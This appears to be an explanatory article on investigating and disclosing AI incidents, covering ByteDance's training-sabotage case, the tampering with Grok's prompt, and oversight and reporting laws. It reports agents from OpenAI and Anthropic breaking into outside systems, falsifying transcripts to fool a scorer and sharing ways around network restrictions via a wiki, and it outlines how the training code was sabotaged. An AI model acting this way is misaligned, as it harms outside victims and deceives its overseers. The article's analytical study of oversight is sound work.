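When a person sabotages an AI system, investigators can look for familiar kinds of evidence, such as login records and a motive. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance also said rumors of losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated.

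Tian's accusers describe something longer and more elaborate. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* opposed giving a prize to a paper with Tian as first author, and alleged five months of sabotage against at least two projects. In October 2026, hours after Tian told his side on a podcast, former colleagues published a detailed statement. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarizes it.

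The statement accuses Tian of altering PyTorch, the software that ran the training, on a shared group of machines. One change allegedly doubled the corrections that training applied to the model, while the logs still showed normal values. Another allegedly made a process drop out of the group at random, with a probability between 1 in 262,144 and 1 in 2,097,152 each time. If 100 processes each ran that risk once a second, training would fail about every 44 minutes at the highest probability and about every six hours at the lowest.

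Failures at that rate don't necessarily look suspicious. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. The frequent crashes at ByteDance were therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and the team spent months looking for ordinary faults. The statement says Tian attended the troubleshooting meetings and adjusted his code in response.

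凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a chance discovery that provided the stronger evidence. On July 30, 2024, a team member noticed altered code on one machine. According to the statement, login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used that machine. The next day, a colleague found scripts in Tian's folder that seemed designed to disrupt training.

Tian admits interfering, but on a much smaller scale. He says he used a program written with ChatGPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. He denies touching anyone else's experiments.

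If the code and login records are genuine, Tian's version doesn't explain them. Someone who only wanted to stop one person's jobs had no need to falsify logged values or, as the statement also alleges, reset the dates on altered files. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that the first affected project used fewer than 100 chips, which is hard to reconcile with a protest against someone monopolizing them. But the article notes that the statement is one side's account and that Tian had not formally answered it. The public has seen only the records that the accusers chose to publish. 凤凰网科技 checked the online profiles of three signers, which helps confirm who they are but not what they allege. Both sides have something at stake, since Tian's new company had just raised nearly $30 million and the statement urged investors to look into his past.

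The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a much narrower finding than five months of sabotage. It rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

In another Chinese case, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

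### The changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI published much less evidence about its own case. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. The next day, xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt, its standing instructions, without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The company said the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

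A human cause fits this behavior well, because a software fault would be unlikely to make a chatbot return to one political topic whatever the question. Grok's replies to users also described an instruction in its prompt to accept the claims as real, though a chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence. None of this establishes who wrote the instruction or whether someone senior had approved it.

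Gizmodo wrote that xAI's answers "just leave us with more questions". The company named nobody, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to those responsible. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

xAI reversed the change, promised stricter checks and put Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice later changes, provided that the company publishes the prompts it really uses. It doesn't show who edited the prompt on May 14. A record of that edit, with the account that made it and the review it skipped, would have answered most of the critics' questions, and xAI presumably had one.

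### Do altered records prove guilt?

If the reset file dates are genuine, they are damaging to Tian, because accidents rarely produce them. Altered records are weaker evidence of sabotage when they also turn up in innocent cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one incident in 100 is sabotage, so the odds of sabotage are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the records. Suppose also that saboteurs alter the records 60% of the time, and that records are altered in 5% of accidents, for instance because a repair wiped part of a log. In the second row of the table, the 5% becomes 30%.

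| Accidents with altered records | Sabotage cases with altered records, out of 100 | Accidents with altered records, out of 9,900 | Chance that an incident with altered records is sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 30% | 60 | 2,970 | 2% |

If records are altered after 60% of sabotage cases and 5% of accidents, altered records are 12 times as likely after sabotage. Finding them raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 11% (odds of 12 to 99), so an accident is still about eight times as likely. If records are altered after 30% of accidents, they are only twice as likely after sabotage, and finding them raises the probability from 1% to about 2%.

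One such clue is therefore rarely enough, but several can be. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 12 times as likely after sabotage, would raise the probability from 1% to about 95%. The accusations against Tian combine login records, scripts and altered files, but all of this evidence comes from the same accusers, which makes the case weaker than it would be with independent sources.

Falsified transcripts are poor evidence that OpenAI's agents intended to harm anyone, because in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. An agent that attacked nobody and was only trying to raise its score had the same reason to falsify its transcript as one that broke into Hugging Face. The falsified entries do show that agents were willing to cheat.

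Investigators learn more by asking whom an agent meant to fool. In its searches, METR found that agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. If many agents had tried to hide the attack from OpenAI's staff, that would have been much stronger evidence that the agents expected people to object and wanted to keep them from stepping in. METR warns that its searches could have missed worse examples.

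Intact records don't rule out sabotage either. With the numbers in the first row, they lower its probability from 1% to about 0.4%, because 40% of saboteurs leave the records alone. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing is only modestly reassuring.

### When air-crash investigators call in the police

Under international rules, air-crash investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. If they suspect unlawful interference, such as a bomb or a hijacking, they must inform the aviation security authorities.

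US law goes further. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally leads crash investigations, but it must give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the circumstances reasonably indicate a possible intentional crime. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation. Keeping the two inquiries separate helps both, because pilots and mechanics are likely to speak more freely to people who aren't trying to prosecute them, and the FBI has the powers to search homes and gather evidence for a trial.

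Handing a case from safety investigators to criminal investigators can be contentious. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Within weeks the NTSB was preparing to pass the case to the FBI, but Egyptian officials objected and the NTSB kept it. The board's 2002 report attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and did not determine why he made them. Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault.

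A similar handover makes sense for an AI incident when the suspect is a person, as at ByteDance, but it works less well when the suspect is a model. Detectives investigating a pilot can look into his debts, his messages and his state of mind in the weeks before the flight. For an agent, the nearest substitutes are its training records and re-runs, which the developer usually controls. The threat of prison also won't deter a model or make it confess.

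It is also unclear whether the suspect would be a single run or the model itself. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one research model, and METR found one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. That agent is innocent if each run is judged separately. But the same weights produced both the refusal and the attack, so investigators who treat the model as the suspect would have to find out how often it attacks and under what conditions.

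Legal ideas about intent don't transfer easily either. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to describe a behavior, a model's tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Courts usually also consider whether a reckless person knew of the risk, and Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 did. So far, the problem has mostly not come up because legal cases have dealt with people, such as Wang and Tian, and companies. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the court may never have to decide what the agents intended.

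## Disclosure: who must report, who does and who checks

Claude models had been breaking into outside systems since January 2026, but Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, but that apparently did not prompt Anthropic to look. The announcement did not identify whose models were responsible, so other AI companies had little reason to suspect their own and did not know what to look for until OpenAI's statement.

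Disclosure also helped other companies study the problem. Anthropic used details of the attack that OpenAI had published to build its simulated version, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow rules such as confirming that each task can be solved and writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access".

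These benefits depended on OpenAI's decision to speak. Nolan reports that no US law required the company to disclose incidents of this kind.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act covers four kinds of incident:

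- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behavior.

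The public can't see these reports because the act exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

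Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines of 15 days and two days come from the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act, not from Article 55 as Nolan states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must still report serious incidents but isn't bound by the fixed deadlines.

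| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
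| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Normally nothing |

### Would these rules have covered the wiki?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki incident. The text of SB 53 supports him. Nobody died or was hurt when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and nobody stole a model. The agents shared ways around their network restrictions, which comes closest to the fourth kind of incident, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that cheating on questions about US statistics did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

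The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. Agents falsified entries in their transcripts to fool a scorer they believed was checking them. ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke that deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. Whether the deception increased catastrophic risk is debatable, and the company decides first. If it decides the threshold wasn't met, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that there was a decision to review.

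New York nearly had a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to report a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly showed an increased risk of serious harm. The wiki agents would easily have met the first condition but might not have met the second.

Even the EU's definition doesn't fit the wiki well. About 17,000 unwanted edits to a nearly abandoned site are a nuisance, but hardly serious harm to property. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that spills onto a public website counts as real-world testing. OpenAI still sent the European Commission a report, perhaps because it interpreted the duty broadly or preferred to be safe.

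The Commission would not say when the report arrived. If the 15-day limit applied and OpenAI employees understood what they were seeing when they first visited the wiki on June 21, the report was due on July 6. The next day, OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report could have given a regulator a reason to ask how OpenAI was isolating its agents, though it would not have warned Hugging Face.

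After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. That would be legal, because a letter from individual members of Congress doesn't compel a reply.

### What the companies have promised

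OpenAI announced its own disclosure process on September 16, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

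The process is broader than any of the laws because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI also says it favors disclosure when the importance of an incident is unclear. As far as the published descriptions show, three of the six incidents OpenAI published that day involved no outside website or service. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report any of the six.

However, OpenAI expects to use the slow track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties, which are the cases outsiders most need to know about. Security or legal obligations can delay the details further. If the process had existed in June, six business days from June 21 would have ended on June 29, more than a week before the run that attacked Hugging Face. But the wiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI might have used the slow track, which has no deadline. The company says it may publish an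 initial notice before it finishes an investigation. A deadline for that notice would solve much of the problem.

Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping to its deadlines. It made another disclosure on September 25, seven business days after announcing the process, but that doesn't show whether the disclosure was late. To check, they would need to know when someone flagged the case, when reviewers chose a track, and which track they chose. OpenAI could publish all three with each incident with very little effort.

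Anthropic's plan is less specific. In September it said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behavior, with clear criteria for what to report and when, but it did not give the criteria or any deadlines in that announcement.

Anthropic has made some promises that can be checked. On July 30 it said it would release the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident within a week. In a September 9 post it presented the release as new, which suggests that the transcript came about a month late, unless an earlier version had already appeared. In the same post it promised an assessment of the incident in the UK institute's tests, which it delivered in October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) covered the assessment on October 26.

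The delays before the summer's disclosures varied far more than these rules would allow:

| Incident | When the company knew | When the public learned | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | July 19 | July 21 | 2 days | OpenAI's statement, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | July 24 | July 30 | 6 days | Anthropic's statement |
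| January break-in (Anthropic) | August | September 9 | Between about 1 and 6 weeks | Anthropic's statement |
| Three break-ins (Google) | Late July | September 18 | About 7 weeks | A newspaper report, which Google confirmed |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | June 21, if the visits mark the discovery | September 4 | About 11 weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |

Both of the longest delays ended when outsiders published the story. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern. The table also excludes incidents that companies have kept quiet, and including them would make the typical delay longer.

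Anthropic's first disclosure is the best evidence that voluntary reporting can work. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet for a long time. It told the victims three days after finding the incidents and the public three days after that.

### What investors learn

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to disclose important bad news to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in these companies' filings. They matched 21 listed companies to 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They then read what each company filed in the year after each incident, including annual and quarterly reports and notices of major events.

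| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about AI risks | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. An investor who read that a company's AI "may produce harmful results" would not learn that it had already done so.

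The study does not show that companies broke the law. Companies must disclose information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and an incident can be serious for its victims without affecting the value of a huge company. The seven incidents that appeared in filings mostly involved large costs or formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla did not detect a tendency for more harmful incidents to appear in filings more often, but seven cases are too few to rule one out.

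Company size may explain part of the result. The five companies with the most incidents, led by Alphabet and Meta, account for 254 of the 307, and only three of those 254 appear in the filings in any specific form. For the other 16 companies, four of 53 do. This is consistent with the same incident mattering less to investors in a larger company, but the numbers are small.

The figure also doesn't measure how many incidents companies hide, because the study covered only incidents in the database, which were already public. The study could not have counted an incident that nobody had reported, as was the case with Anthropic's January break-in until September. It also left out 243 incidents because they involved private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when the researchers copied the database in July 2026. The study does show that someone looking for AI incidents after the fact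 would learn very little from securities filings, even about well-known cases.

Security breaches fall under a stricter rule, which says a listed company must file a notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. But the rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data, so it is a better fit for a company whose systems an agent broke into than for the company that was running the agent.

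### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

A disclosure contains what the company found and chose to publish. METR and Redwood Research provided the outside check on the Hugging Face attack. On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered:

1. which models took part
2. what instructions the agents had
3. what the agents did, and in what order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they tried to conceal their actions
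6. whether they worked together
7. whether the test itself contributed to the behavior

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded how training produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation.

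The terms left out the broader pattern of incidents, which included the wiki episode. People at OpenAI apparently knew about the episode when the two sides agreed on the terms, but it did not become public until nine days after METR's report. Investigators who were free to ask about similar incidents might have learned of it in August, but only if someone at OpenAI had told them or given them the records.

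The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's model for its analysis.

METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. METR could state whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. It noted in the report that OpenAI had cut one passage, about how the research model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't see what effect OpenAI's comments had.

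Critics thought these terms were too restrictive. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need the companies' goodwill to keep their access, so they have to consider how hard they can push. He wanted "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they needed.

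METR accepted mainly for practical reasons. It said that bringing in independent researchers early was very valuable and that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had also argued that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. On that view, the August report was a first step, but the critics were judging it as a complete inquiry.

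The results partly support both sides. METR tested whether OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was complete, showed that it wasn't, and obtained about a thousand more. Investigators who only wanted to stay on good terms with the company would have had little reason to run that test. But METR got the extra transcripts because OpenAI agreed to provide them. If OpenAI had refused, METR could only have complained in its report.

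### Anthropic's broader access

Anthropic offered METR better terms for investigating its four incidents. The table compares the two arrangements with what METR has said a thorough investigation needs.

| What METR asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Not the main one | In July, under discussion for the relevant models |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI | Access that extends beyond the period of the incidents |
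| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Searching the training data for similar behavior | Out of scope | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its report on these incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, and a longer investigation may be a better one. For now, almost everything the public knows about why Claude attacked outsiders comes from Anthropic, apart from the UK institute's work on its own case.

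In October Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access, so that METR could assess risks from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not own shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

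METR published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, and they show how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic made no redactions, even though they called its report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. A company with a veto therefore doesn't always use it to block criticism, but readers would never have heard of a blocked review unless METR had been free to mention it.

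The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on more access but published less evidence. It assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. If the incident report is redacted in the same way, METR might be able to tell readers that a certain kind of training made Claude reckless without showing them why it thinks so.

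Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that the field isn't ready for "auditing" because it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can give a one-page opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to check a balance sheet. Researchers still disagree about what it means for Claude to believe something, so an opinion about its motives is worth much less without the evidence behind it.

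Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the arrangement itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them; an accountant with such ties might have to step aside.

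The point about authority is stronger. Social ties may make an investigator too charitable, but other researchers can correct for that if they can see the evidence, whereas they can't make up for an investigation that the company has ended. Bank supervisors can stay because they have a legal right to be there.

### Employees who speak out

Insiders are sometimes the only people who can reveal that a company knew about an incident. In the wiki case, Reuters relied on anonymous employees for its account of what OpenAI's officials knew.

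SB 53 would give those employees little protection. It prohibits AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, so it doesn't cover talking to a journalist. An engineer who noticed the wiki edits while fixing a network problem might not be covered, and neither would someone at an outside tester such as Irregular.

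The narrow rules on which incidents must be reported therefore also limit the protection for employees. If the wiki episode was neither a reportable incident nor a sign of catastrophic risk, an employee who told the state about it may have had no special protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects employees who report other violations of the law.

The act does require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The anonymity goes beyond OpenAI's own process, in which an employee who appeals to senior leadership presumably has to be identified. Neither process gets information out of a company if its leaders want to withhold it.

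EU law goes further. Its whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. They would probably give little protection to an employee in San Francisco.

### The lawsuit and the case for a public investigator

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and alleges that inadequate safeguards made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. The state still has to prove these allegations.

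The suit could produce evidence that METR could not get. Each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that destroys evidence. The state could ask for OpenAI's internal messages about the June alarm, which staff decided did not justify stopping a run. It could also ask what the company knew about the wiki by then, if the judge finds that relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable. In the Cruise and Tesla cases, investigators learned the most about what a company knew or held once they could look beyond its official answers.

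But a lawsuit is slow, and the parties may settle before much of the evidence becomes public. Lawyers on both sides want to win, so they have no particular reason to find out how training produced the agents' behavior unless it helps their case. A lawsuit may also make OpenAI's researchers more careful about what they write down or tell outsiders.

Some people therefore want an AI equivalent of the NTSB, the US air-crash investigator. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2016. The NTSB can demand records and testimony, and it is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. Manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board controls the work and decides what to publish. It can't fine anyone, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

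In the Hugging Face case, such powers would have removed most of the restrictions that critics complained about. A board could have set its own dates, asked about similar incidents, ordered OpenAI to keep the research model in a form that investigators could run, and come back a third time without the company's consent.

A new board would still have trouble finding staff. The people who know how to investigate an agent's reasoning mostly work at AI companies or at groups such as METR, so the board would probably inherit some of the social ties that Gyges criticizes. It would also need a way to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Companies would still ask for redactions, but the board would make the final decision.

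It would also have to hear about incidents. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The wiki case shows why the public should be able to report, but also how much public reporting can miss. The moderator took the posts for spam and might not have thought of reporting them to an AI regulator.

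### Do penalties discourage looking?

The main argument against strict reporting laws is that they might make companies less willing to search their records. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so the deadline never starts for a company that doesn't search. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was voluntary, and it could only have made the company look worse.

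A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and that outsiders would discover one in five unreported incidents anyway. Staying ignorant is then cheaper on average unless the company expects to lose more than $50 million when outsiders expose an incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds little, because a one-in-five chance of paying it costs $200,000 on average. The fine also applies only when a company fails to report an incident it knows about, so a company that never looked might not owe it.

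When companies choose what to disclose, they have the most reason to hide the cases that would embarrass them most. OpenAI had a plausible reason for treating the wiki posts as research, and Google decided that its break-ins didn't need public disclosure. Each company may have believed its own reasoning, but under a voluntary system nobody else can review that reasoning in time.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that disclosure gets companies sued. OpenAI did disclose the attack, but the break-in was already public, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. Investigators would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, and silence would have made its position much worse. A suit against Anthropic over break-ins that no victim had noticed would better test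 whether courts punish companies for disclosing incidents.

Aviation has partly solved this problem by being more lenient with people who report promptly. A US pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. An AI law could reduce penalties for companies that find and report an incident quickly, and reserve large penalties for companies that conceal incidents or delete the records.

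Leniency gives companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents, but it doesn't require them to look. The EU's code of practice suggests that companies watch for serious incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers. Those sources would not have revealed the January break-in, which was recorded only in Anthropic's transcripts and possibly on the victim's machines. A more useful rule would require companies to search their own transcripts when a competitor discloses a new kind of incident and to publish, within a fixed time, at least a short notice of any break-in they find. Anthropic did both voluntarily in July. With a 15-day limit, Google's break-ins would have become public by mid-August, about five weeks before a newspaper revealed them.
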